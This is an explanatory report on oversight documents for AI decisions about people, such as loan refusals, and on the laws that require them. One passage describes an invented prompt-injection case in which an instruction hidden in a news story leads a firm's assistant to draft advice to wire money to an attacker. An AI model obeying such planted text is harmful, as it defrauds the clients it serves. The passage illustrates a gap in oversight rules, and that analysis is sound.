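# Standard documents for AI oversight: explanation specifications, recourse playbooks and harm-linked evaluation reports

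## The documents, the people who use them, and an example

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit, or to advise the staff who decide. Overseeing such a system means finding out how it treats people and getting it corrected when it treats them wrongly. Most of the people who do this never watch the system run. They work from documents that record what the organisation tested, what it told the people it turned down, and what it did when they objected. A documentation artefact is any document or structured record that has a fixed form, a named owner and a version, and that someone else can check. Three such artefacts are used for decisions about individuals: the explanation specification, the recourse playbook and the harm-linked evaluation report.

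### Why oversight depends on written evidence

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General about its lending and its scoring models (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations. The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that until 2018 underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, and that Earnest had no written policy for these exceptions and no practice of recording them. Staff who refused an application chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and if the true reason was not listed, they chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model produced nothing specific, an employee who could not see inside the scoring model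 had to work out why it had refused the applicant. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall harder on one protected group than on another.

Nobody can review an override that wasn't recorded, and an applicant who is given the wrong reason will fix or dispute the wrong thing. Much of the remedy was therefore paperwork too. Earnest must run fair-lending tests every year and keep an inventory of its models and when each was used. It must also keep documentation of each algorithmic decision for four years, and hold data on every application, including the inputs, the model's prediction and what the company did with it.

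More generally, written documents are needed because one decision reveals very little about whether a model is reliable. Reliability has to be judged from the model's track record over many cases, which takes statistical training. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which experts produce assurance through documentation, validation, auditing and monitoring, and the public is entitled to receive it. Huang and Grote add that the burden of proving a model reliable falls on developers and decision-makers, but a person who challenges a refusal in her own case has to find the error herself. That is hard for someone who sees only one file, and how hard depends on what the organisation wrote down and will hand over.

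Court records support the same conclusion, with reservations. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and claimants with none succeeded in 1 of 11. The gap surely overstates the effect of access. The group without access is small, and Stewart, who coded the cases alone, leaned towards "partial access" in borderline cases where the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for claimants with strong cases. Stewart calls the finding diagnostic and does not claim that access caused the wins.

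### Five parties, three documents

The provider builds an AI system or puts it on the market (Colorado law uses the word "developer"). The deployer uses the system in its own decisions. One company can be both, but a deployer often buys its system and may not know how it produced the score behind a refusal letter. An overseer is a person who monitors the system or reviews its outputs and can intervene, such as an underwriter who can override a score. The affected person is the person the decision is about. Auditors and regulators take no part in the decision but check, afterwards or at intervals, whether the other parties did what they said they would.

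These people need different written information. Smith and Luka (2026), in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, compare their needs to those of people in a building, where occupants need signs and exits, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. The three documents correspond roughly to these three sets of needs.

| Document | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
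| Explanation specification | A document stating, for each role, what the organisation must explain, when, in what form, and how it will test the explanation | Who must be able to understand what about a decision? |
| Recourse playbook | A written procedure for telling people about adverse decisions and for handling corrections, appeals, reviews and remedies | What can a person do about a decision, and what must the organisation do in return? |
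| Harm-linked evaluation report | A test report that ties each measurement to a named harm, the people exposed, a limit set in advance and a consequence if the system misses it | Whom does the system hurt, how badly, and what happens then? |

The deployer is normally responsible for the explanation specification and the recourse playbook, since it deals with the affected person. Evaluation involves both companies because the provider can test the model, but only the deployer knows who applies and what happens to them.

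Stewart's list of the ways a challenge can fail is a fair test of whether three documents are enough. According to Stewart, a challenge fails if the person gets no reason, gets a reason but no evidence to check it against, has evidence but nowhere to take it, faces reviewers who have no standards to apply, or wins and nothing changes. An explanation specification deals with missing reasons and, if it requires the organisation to disclose the data it used, with part of the evidence problem. The recourse playbook has to supply the forum, the standards and the remedy. But all five failures concern one person and one decision. A refused applicant cannot see whether the system refuses people like her too often, because that requires comparing thousands of cases, which is the purpose of the evaluation report.

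### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

AI developers already publish several kinds of standard document. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the datasheet, which accompanies a dataset and records why and how its creators made it, what it contains and which uses they recommend. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defined the model card as a one- or two-page record of a trained model's intended uses and its performance, broken down by groups of people and conditions of use. A system card, as originally defined in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues), gives an overview of all the components of a system, including human reviewers, and how they interact.

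The system card was created because a model card describes only the model, not the system that uses it. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that the same image classifier can be used in a filter for harmful posts or in a recommendation feed, which affect the user in completely different ways. The term has since moved away from meaning a diagram of a system's components. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and consists mostly of results from tests before release.

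A deployer can draw on all of these, although Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* that developers often leave key fields out. They do not replace the three documents in the table. A model card describes performance over groups, so it cannot explain why a bank refused a particular applicant. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use model cards to pursue remedies, but in a survey that Smith and Luka report, only 32% of end users had ever opened one. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable rules for AI agents, identifies the larger gap, which is that existing cards describe how developers trained or tested a system but not how it must behave in use. An explanation specification and a playbook consist almost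 entirely of obligations that apply in use.

### Explanation, recourse and contestation

In the opening example of Stewart's paper, an algorithmic system refuses a woman's loan application. The notice gives her an explanation: insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. Recourse would mean changing her circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently, for instance by paying down a debt and applying again next year. Contestation would mean challenging the existing decision as wrong or unjustified. Suppose, to add a detail that is not in Stewart, that her file still lists a car loan she cleared in the spring. Advice to pay down debt is then useless to her, because she needs the lender to correct the file and decide again.

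Huang and Grote distinguish recourse from contestation by time, with recourse aimed at a future decision and contestation at a past one. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes them by their assumptions, since recourse assumes that the decision was valid and contestation starts from the presumption that it may not have been. The two tests agree in most cases, but the assumption about validity matters more to whoever drafts the refusal letters, because a letter that lists only things to improve presupposes that the refusal was right.

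Explanation and contestation also differ in who is in control. The organisation chooses what goes into an explanation, and the information flows one way, whereas in a contestation, as Stewart describes it, the affected person directs the inquiry. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations alone will not help her much, because common explanation methods, even combined with good human intuition, can show that a model errs somewhere among cases like hers, but not that it erred in her case. They name three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: wrong data that would change the result once corrected, relevant facts that the model never considered and that overrule its prediction, and conflicting predictions from other equally well-supported models. In practice, she can get most of this evidence only from the deployer or the provider, so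 a playbook has to say how she asks for it.

### An invented lender

Consider a lender that receives 40,000 applications a year and refuses 12,000 of them, which is 30%, or about 230 refusals a week. It buys its scoring model from a provider that keeps the model secret. The lender's staff can send in an applicant's figures and read the score that comes back, and that is all they can do. For illustration, here is the formula that they never see:

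score = 560 − 3u + 2t − 20m

Card utilisation, u, is the percentage of an applicant's credit-card limits in use. The number of months in the current job, t, is capped at 60, and m is the number of missed payments in the past year. The pass mark is 500. The highest score is 680, for an applicant with no card debt, at least five years in the job and no missed payments.

One applicant has u = 60, t = 18 and m = 1. The score is 560 − 180 + 36 − 20 = 396, which is 104 points too low, so the lender refuses the application. Compared with the best possible score, the applicant loses 180 points for card utilisation, 84 for a short time in the job and 20 for the missed payment. A loan officer without the formula might well assume that the missed payment was the main reason, because it looks the worst, and would then cite the least important of the three factors in the letter.

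Real scoring models use many more inputs and seldom reduce to a line of arithmetic, but anybody can check a claim about this one by hand. The example also separates the prediction made by the provider's model from the decision made by the lender, which people tend to treat as one act. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The provider's secrecy covers only the score, so the lender can still record what data it sent, what it did with the answer, who could overrule it and what became of the applicant. Smith and Luka make the same point about deployers in general, who can document how their own system should operate, what risks it brings and who answers for it even when the model is opaque.

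### How the documents feed one another

Suppose the lender's evaluators check a sample of refused files against bank records and find that some payments recorded as missed had arrived on time. In their report, they name the harm, refusal based on a false record, and work out who is exposed to it. One false missed payment lowers a score by 20 points, so an applicant refused with a recorded score between 480 and 499 would have passed without it. The applicant with 396 would fail either way. The evaluators cannot calculate this from a secret formula, but they can resubmit the corrected files and count how many now pass.

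That finding should change the explanation specification. If the refusal letter gives only "payment history" as the reason, hardly anyone will spot a mistake. So the lender amends the specification to require each letter to state the number of missed payments on file, with the month and creditor for each. An applicant who paid on time can now see that the record is wrong.

The playbook then specifies who receives the objection, what proof is enough, the deadline, and which staff member corrects the file and reruns the score. If the corrected score passes, the lender withdraws the refusal. The playbook should also require the lender to report the error to whoever supplied the data. Otherwise the applicant will face the same false entry at the next lender, much as in Stewart's example of a credit bureau that admits a mistake but doesn't correct the record.

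The lender logs every objection with its ground and outcome, and sends the log to the evaluators before their next round. A cluster of successful objections about one data supplier shows them where to draw a larger sample. The totals are harder to interpret, because the log includes only people who read the letter, recognised the error and found the time to write. Few objections may mean that the records are accurate, or that the letters are unreadable. To find out which, the evaluators have to keep sampling refusals that nobody challenged. If they find many errors there but few in the log, the lender needs to fix the letter or the appeals procedure next, regardless of how well the model performs.

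## Choosing which documents to adopt

The lender can adopt an existing format, extend one, or write its own. An existing format takes the least work and lets outsiders compare organisations, provided that people fill it in and it covers the right things. A new format can fit the lender's decisions exactly, but no auditor will have seen it before and the lender will have to maintain it alone.

Many documentation formats already exist, including datasheets, model cards, system cards, EvalCards for test results, audit cards, and AI Cards for risk documentation. In August 2026, *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* added Fairness Cards, which record how someone ran a fairness test, including the prompts and scoring rules. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, decided against an entirely new standard because developers might not adopt another framework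 and existing cards already share some fields. They instead proposed a common core of 20 to 30 fields on top of the existing formats.

### How completely developers fill in existing formats

Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of five frontier models from late 2025 (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight.

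The content was uneven too. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20% mentioned interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

The team then scored 50 models automatically. For each item on a checklist, software searched public sources, and three language models independently labelled the result as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority label was used. The checklist totals 100 points, including 25 for safety evaluation and 20 for critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gap concerned deceptive behaviour by models, an item worth 4 points. Together, the 50 models lost 148 of a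 possible 200 points on it. They lost 124 of a possible 200 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. The whole exercise cost less than $3, but Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders, so small differences between scores mean little.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies instead of documents. It checked 13 developers of large general-purpose models against 100 indicators. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average a year earlier was 58, but the 2025 index made some indicators stricter, added 55 new ones and left only 9 unchanged, so the drop is weak evidence of how companies' behaviour changed. Participation is better evidence of a retreat from transparency. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30%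 of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% in 2024.

xAI, then, sits near the top of one ranking and shares last place in the other, although both appeared in December 2025. The two teams did not assess identical sets of models, but most of the gap probably comes from the checklists. The index gives a third of its points to the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, and another third to how people use the model and how the company handles the consequences. The Atlas gives most weight to safety testing. A completeness score therefore means little without the list behind it, and nobody wrote either list with a refused loan applicant in mind. The Atlas allots 3 points out of 100 to fairness and bias and none to appeals. The index used to cover appeals against a developer's enforcement of its usage policy, but Wan and colleagues replaced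 those indicators in 2025.

Three papers from 2026 find similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* covers about 97,500 automatically generated bills of materials, machine-readable inventories of what went into a model. The inventories were structurally valid but often had little or no information about intended use, technical limitations and safety risks. *ES-Trace* scored 26 model cards on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing and found that they largely neglected social and labour matters. Most of the variation was between model families. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that the number of downloads explains less than 1% of the variation in how complete the documentation is. A buyer therefore can't assume that a popular model has good documents, and should read them before signing a contract.

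### What the templates leave out

Even a fully completed template would leave out many ethical requirements. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares 43 such requirements, drawn mostly from 26 published guidelines, with three templates and ten actual model cards. The original model-card template covers 20 of the 43. FactSheets, an IBM format that describes a whole AI system, cover 24, and Explainability Fact Sheets, which deal only with explanations, cover 6. Together, five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 requirements, and five cards for popular models covered 11.

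Several of the omissions matter for loan decisions. The model-card template has no field for how and to whom the model's predictions are explainable, how a human can override them, or how people can contest harmful behaviour. FactSheets include explanation and contestation but not overrides. None of the ten cards covered any of these three topics. Only the two kinds of fact sheet require developers to describe how they tested the quality of explanations, and none of the 26 guidelines does.

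Ten cards are a small sample, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. Some of the omissions are also reasonable, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know how a particular bank handles appeals.

Yang and colleagues found the same gap when they mapped the documentation of 80 widely used projects. Feedback channels and incident reporting had low coverage in every domain, including healthcare and law. Their remedy could make this worse. They weight each documentation field by the share of 240 projects that already fill it in, so a field that 24 projects document gets a weight of 0.1, and they advise teams with little time to start with the highest-weighted fields. They state that the weight does not measure importance, but a team that follows the advice will reach incident reporting late because other teams neglected it.

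### Extending a format: the TechOps templates

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) extends the existing formats to meet the documentation requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It provides three linked templates, for data, models and applications. Each team documents its own part and refers to the other documents instead of copying them. Issued versions never change, so a reader can later see what the organisation had on record at the time. The application template goes well beyond a model card, with sections on deployment, monitoring, incidents and the ways staff can override the system.

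The team tried the templates on three real cases: a dataset of skin tones, a model called ALiSNet that traces a customer's silhouette in photos to recommend clothing sizes, and a system that watches building sites for hazards. It also interviewed 15 people, mostly engineers and researchers, and revised the templates three times. Eight interviewees worried about duplicated information, and seven found the templates too long for someone with a single task. Thirteen did not know what the Act required them to document. Some developers saw no reason to record training settings. In response, the team added explanations of the law, worked examples and colour coding for information that belongs in another document.

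This is decent evidence that practitioners can use the templates, but the study did not test what happens afterwards, such as whether a regulator would accept a completed template or an auditor could catch a false statement in one. Lucaj and colleagues also concede that documentation this thorough takes time and may be hard to keep up. Their ALiSNet example reports that the model's accuracy differs by body shape, and that its average error for the worst-served shapes is still smaller than that of a trained person taking measurements. A lender should imitate this kind of statement because somebody with a tape measure could test it.

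### Is specification the least developed layer?

Oversight may need written rules more than better descriptions. Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that such rules are missing. They divide the oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, into five layers. Legibility makes the agent's behaviour visible. Specification states what the agent may and may not do, in a form a machine can check. Mediation controls what it can affect, evaluation tests it, and escalation brings problems to someone who can act.

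An invented case illustrates the gap. A financial firm's AI assistant drafts emails to clients, and an attacker hides an instruction in a news story that the assistant summarises. The assistant drafts advice to wire money to the attacker's account, and a busy manager sends it. The logs record everything, the assistant uses only its permitted tool, and a daily review catches the problem after the money has gone. But nobody has written a rule that the assistant may use news stories for summaries but not for recommendations.

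Kumar and Jha then compare specification for AI with software engineering, database design and cryptography. Those disciplines have a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining different teams' work, and governance practices such as version histories and sign-off. Kumar and Jha conclude that specification for AI has none of these.

The evidence for ranking specification last among the five layers is thin. Kumar and Jha looked at a selection of agent frameworks, policy languages and system cards, and left a structured survey for a later paper. They compare specification with three outside disciplines but don't test the other four layers the same way, so they can't show that it is the weakest. They even describe escalation as having a weak presence in working systems. They say existing specification work with the four features would refute them, and one of their own examples,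 Cedar, comes close. They praise Cedar, a language for writing access rules, for its formal semantics, its versioning and the way its rules combine. They reply that it handles security and cannot naturally express rules about a model's outputs. That is fair, but it means some such work does exist for part of the problem. Their prototype has no measured results yet.

The argument holds up better if it is narrowed to the claim that evaluators need a rule to compare the facts with. Suppose the loan officer's letter to the applicant with a score of 396 gives the missed payment as the main reason. The lender has the letter and the score on file, and an evaluator who resubmits the application with different figures can find out that card utilisation took off nine times as many points. But the evaluator cannot say that the letter broke the lender's rules unless the lender has written down that the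 letter must name the factor that took off the most points.

However, software can't check every rule needed for decisions about people. It can confirm that a letter states the number of missed payments, but the lender has to ask some applicants to find out whether they understand the letter.

### Criteria for a document worth auditing

Kumar and Jha also explain how to trace an incident to a rule. The incident record must carry the rule's version number, and that number must lead to the rule's exact text and to whoever is responsible for it. If either link is missing, an auditor can't tell which rule applied or who should fix it. A document worth auditing therefore needs a version number and a named owner. It also needs a named reader, because the TechOps interviews show that a document written for everyone quickly becomes too long to be useful.

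A document's claims must be specific enough to disprove. "Every refusal letter states the number of missed payments on file" is a useful claim because a single exception among the year's 12,000 letters would disprove it. An auditor can't use a claim like "We treat applicants fairly", since no file could contradict it.

Each claim should point to its evidence, here the archive of letters and the lender's search of it. Wan and colleagues apply this rule strictly, counting a company's evaluation as reproducible only if the company has published the code and prompts. They are sensibly lenient when a company lacks a fact, and may give it credit for saying so and naming the party that has it. The lender will need many such entries, because its provider keeps the model secret.

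Finally, the document must state what happens if a claim turns out to be false. For the missing payment count, the lender might send a corrected letter and restart the applicant's time to object. Otherwise the auditor's finding may have no effect, like the successful challenges in Stewart's list that change nothing.

The table applies these criteria to what each format calls for, regardless of how well people fill it in.

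| Format | Owner and reader | Claims that could be false | Evidence for each claim | Version | Consequence if a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset's creators; people who may use the data | Yes, on contents and collection | Not required | Weak on later changes | None |
| Model card | Developer; people who may use the model | Yes, on performance | Partial: test data and links to papers | Yes | None |
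| FactSheet | Supplier; customers | Yes, on performance, safety and security | Partial: test and audit results | Yes, with a record of changes | Partial: procedures for redress and liability |
| System card, as AI companies now use it | Company; no single reader | Yes, on test results | Partial: often too little detail to repeat a test | Usually one per release | Varies by company |
| TechOps | A team for each template; engineers, lawyers and auditors | Yes, on data, performance and operation | Mostly: links to other documents and logs | Yes, and fixed once issued | Partial: incident and contingency plans |
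| Explanation specification, recourse playbook and harm-linked evaluation report | Named person; a reader for each part | Yes, on duties, deadlines and limits | The organisation must add it | Yes | Yes, if the organisation writes one for every claim |

Existing formats cover claims and versions reasonably well but cover consequences poorly. An organisation can therefore borrow a format for describing data and models, add the missing evidence and consequences, and draft from scratch only its obligations to the people it makes decisions about.

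### The paperwork objection

Sceptics of these documents have a good case. None of these studies measured whether better documents led to fewer people being harmed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to present evaluation results, includes a warning that developers may pass off a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it measures only the reporting. A completed template also no longer shows that anybody thought about the questions, because software can now fill it in. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes software that drafts model cards, and in tests for *MetaGAI* (2026) one language model wrote cards with almost no invented content, although it left out 21% of the fields it should have filled.

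Templates seem to help readers. In a small pilot by Yang and colleagues, participants preferred a restructured card to the original for quick understanding in 58 of 62 comparisons, though everyone saw the cases in the same order. But a document that is easier to read can still be false, and the objection is right about any template that nobody checks and that has no consequences.

With 230 refusals a week, a form that takes five minutes per refusal would also use about 19 hours of staff time every week. The lender should have its software save the inputs, the score and the letter automatically, and ask staff to write something only when they override the score. Earnest did not keep those records. Any other field should be removed unless the owner can name a reader and say what that reader would do differently after seeing the answer.

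### The smallest sensible set

| Organisation | Documents | Borrow or write |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A model card with a version history and links to evidence; the model tests for the harm-linked evaluation report | Borrow the card and extend it; write the tests around named harms |
| Deployer, such as the lender | The provider's card; an explanation specification; a recourse playbook; a harm-linked evaluation report on its own applicants | Borrow the card; write the other three |
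| Small public body | The provider's card; one short document that combines the essentials of all three; a log of objections | Borrow the card; write the rest in a few pages |

These are minimums, and the law may require more. The provider can describe its type of model, its tests and its known weaknesses without publishing the formula. TechOps similarly includes the model type and architecture in the document but leaves out business-critical details, such as how the developer fine-tuned the model.

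In a small public body, such as a town that buys software to rank social housing applications and employs no data scientist, one official can be responsible for the combined document. It should state what every decision letter must explain, who reconsiders a decision and by when, how many rankings staff will check by hand each quarter, and how many errors would make the town stop using the software. If the provider refuses to supply test results, the official should record the refusal, and the town should either check more cases itself or not buy the software.

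## Finding out what the law requires in writing

The law may require more than the minimum set of documents. Statutes seldom require an explanation specification or a recourse playbook by name, but they contain scattered duties to notify, explain, correct, test and keep records. Someone has to collect these duties and assign each one to a document. Which duties apply depends on four things: what the organisation decides, in what role, where and when.

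1. What is the decision? Laws apply to listed kinds of decision, such as granting credit or hiring. Write "refuse a personal loan", because "run the scoring model" won't match anything in a statute.
2. What is the organisation's role? Providers and deployers owe different documents to different readers.
3. Where is the person? A lender often owes duties under the law of the place where the applicant lives, wherever its own head office is.
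4. What are the dates? Besides the day on which a duty starts, it can matter when the provider first sold the system.

For every law that applies, the answers go into one line: who must write what, for whom, and by when.

The invented lender refuses some applications for personal loans and buys its scoring model from a provider. This makes the lender a deployer, and the provider must produce part of the paperwork. Suppose the lender takes applications from residents of the EU, Colorado, California and the UK.

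### The EU: what the provider and the lender must each write

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

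Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for. The law firm Arthur Cox explains this in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a summary of draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, high-risk systems must have human oversight, so the lender can't avoid the rules by having a loan officer sign every refusal.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that shows the system complies and lets the authorities check that it does. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain, starting with the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and accuracy figures for the groups on whom the provider means the system to be used. The file is for regulators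 and the bodies that certify some systems, and Article 11 does not entitle the lender to see it. Since the 2026 amendment, authorities that enforce equality law can also get such documents, in accessible language, through the national regulator.

The lender does receive the instructions for use. Under Article 13, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. A provider that returned only the number 396 would struggle to meet that standard. The instructions must also give the system's accuracy and known limitations. The lender should ask for the instructions before signing a contract, even if the formula stays secret.

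Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. The deployer has to supply those people, who need competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that many teams would offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom the reviewer alerts, and record what happened when the system went wrong.

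Article 26 also requires the lender to:

- follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure that the data is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the regulator if it appears to present a risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

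Two of these duties work differently for financial institutions whose internal governance is already regulated by EU financial services law. Complying with that law counts as monitoring, and they keep the logs with the records it requires. They must still staff the oversight and inform applicants. For everyone else, six months is a short time to keep logs. It covers about 20,000 of the lender's applications, and someone who objects in the eighth month could find that the log of her case is gone.

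A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the lender had bought a model that predicts who will answer an advertisement, and used it to refuse loans. The lender would then have changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and would itself be responsible for the technical documentation. The original provider would have to help by supplying documents, information about known failures and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

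### The EU's new dates

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The rules on classification and the duties of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member governments, on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

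A less obvious change may matter more to the lender. If the provider first sold the model before the new date, the Act applies to the companies that sell and use it only once its design changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so a lender that bought an old model in 2029 could also be exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, and that deadline may apply to the town that ranks housing applications. A provider that keeps rebuilding its scoring model will probably not stay exempt for long. The lender should get the date of first sale in writing, along with a promise to report design changes.

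Small and medium-sized enterprises may supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, on a template that the Commission must produce and certifying bodies must accept. The amendment extends this to "small mid-caps". *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than €150 million. Firms using the simplified form may write less about each item but must still cover all of them. A small lender gains nothing from this directly, because technical documentation is the provider's job.

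### When the right to an explanation takes effect

Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan refusal could well meet these conditions.

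FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the general start date, except for provisions with dates of their own. Article 86 has no date of its own, so an online edition of the Act gives 2 August 2026 for it (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*), but 2 December 2027 for credit scoring (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). The right in Article 86 therefore formally exists already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk, doesn't yet apply.

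The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably takes practical effect on 2 December 2027, when Article 6 starts to apply, and possibly later for older models, because the exemption for them also covers deployers. A refused applicant could argue that the right applies already, since Article 86 requires only that a system be listed in Annex III, and credit scoring is listed today. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. The lender's argument is probably stronger, because Article 6 also contains the exceptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk, so the list alone doesn't determine which systems are high-risk.

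The lender should not wait for the answer. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions made solely by automated means. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may therefore have limited practical impact. Article 86 adds most where a loan officer really weighs the case, since the GDPR right may not cover that decision.

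### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The 2024 act would have required deployers to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. The new act, SB 26-189, drops both requirements and focuses on what people receive before and after a decision. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, healthcare and public benefits, and this clearly includes a score with a pass mark.

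*Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, sets out what developers and deployers must do from 1 January 2027. Developers must give deployers technical documentation that covers intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for using the system and reviewing its results, and must report material updates. Deployers must tell consumers at the point of interaction that they use the technology. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, they must also send a plain-language description of the technology's role. Consumers can ask for the personal data used, have factual errors corrected, and request meaningful human review.

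Both companies must keep compliance records for at least three years. For the lender, that means the files on 120,000 applications, including 36,000 refusals. The act exempts specified entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations, so a lender under heavy federal regulation should check which of the act's duties still apply.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing the act, if a fix is possible. The act gives consumers no new right to sue, but it determines how courts divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases under existing law.

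The Attorney General must also adopt rules by 1 January 2027 detailing the notice required after an adverse decision. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed a draft on 11 August 2026 and took comments until 26 October, or later if the hearing continued. The draft also covers human review and trade secrets. A company preparing its letters in December should draft them from the act and check the final rules before printing the letters.

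Lawsuits could still change the timetable. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and singled out Colorado's 2024 act. In September 2026 the Attorney General's rulemaking page mentioned no court order against the new act and still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date, so the lender should plan for that date.

### Federal credit law, California and the UK

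American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must be specific. "You scored 396 and the pass mark is 500" is not enough, because Regulation B doesn't accept a low score as a sufficient reason. The regulation makes no exception for models whose workings the lender can't see.

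If the lender relied on a credit report to refuse credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute errors. An applicant whose report wrongly shows a missed payment needs this information to challenge the mistake.

One letter can satisfy both federal law and Colorado's duty to describe the technology's role, but the two deadlines are counted from different days. If the lender takes 20 days to decide, it has 10 more days to send the letter under federal law and 30 under Colorado law.

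California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology worked in their case, and let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human instead. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They still apply if a person signs off on the result, unless that person can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

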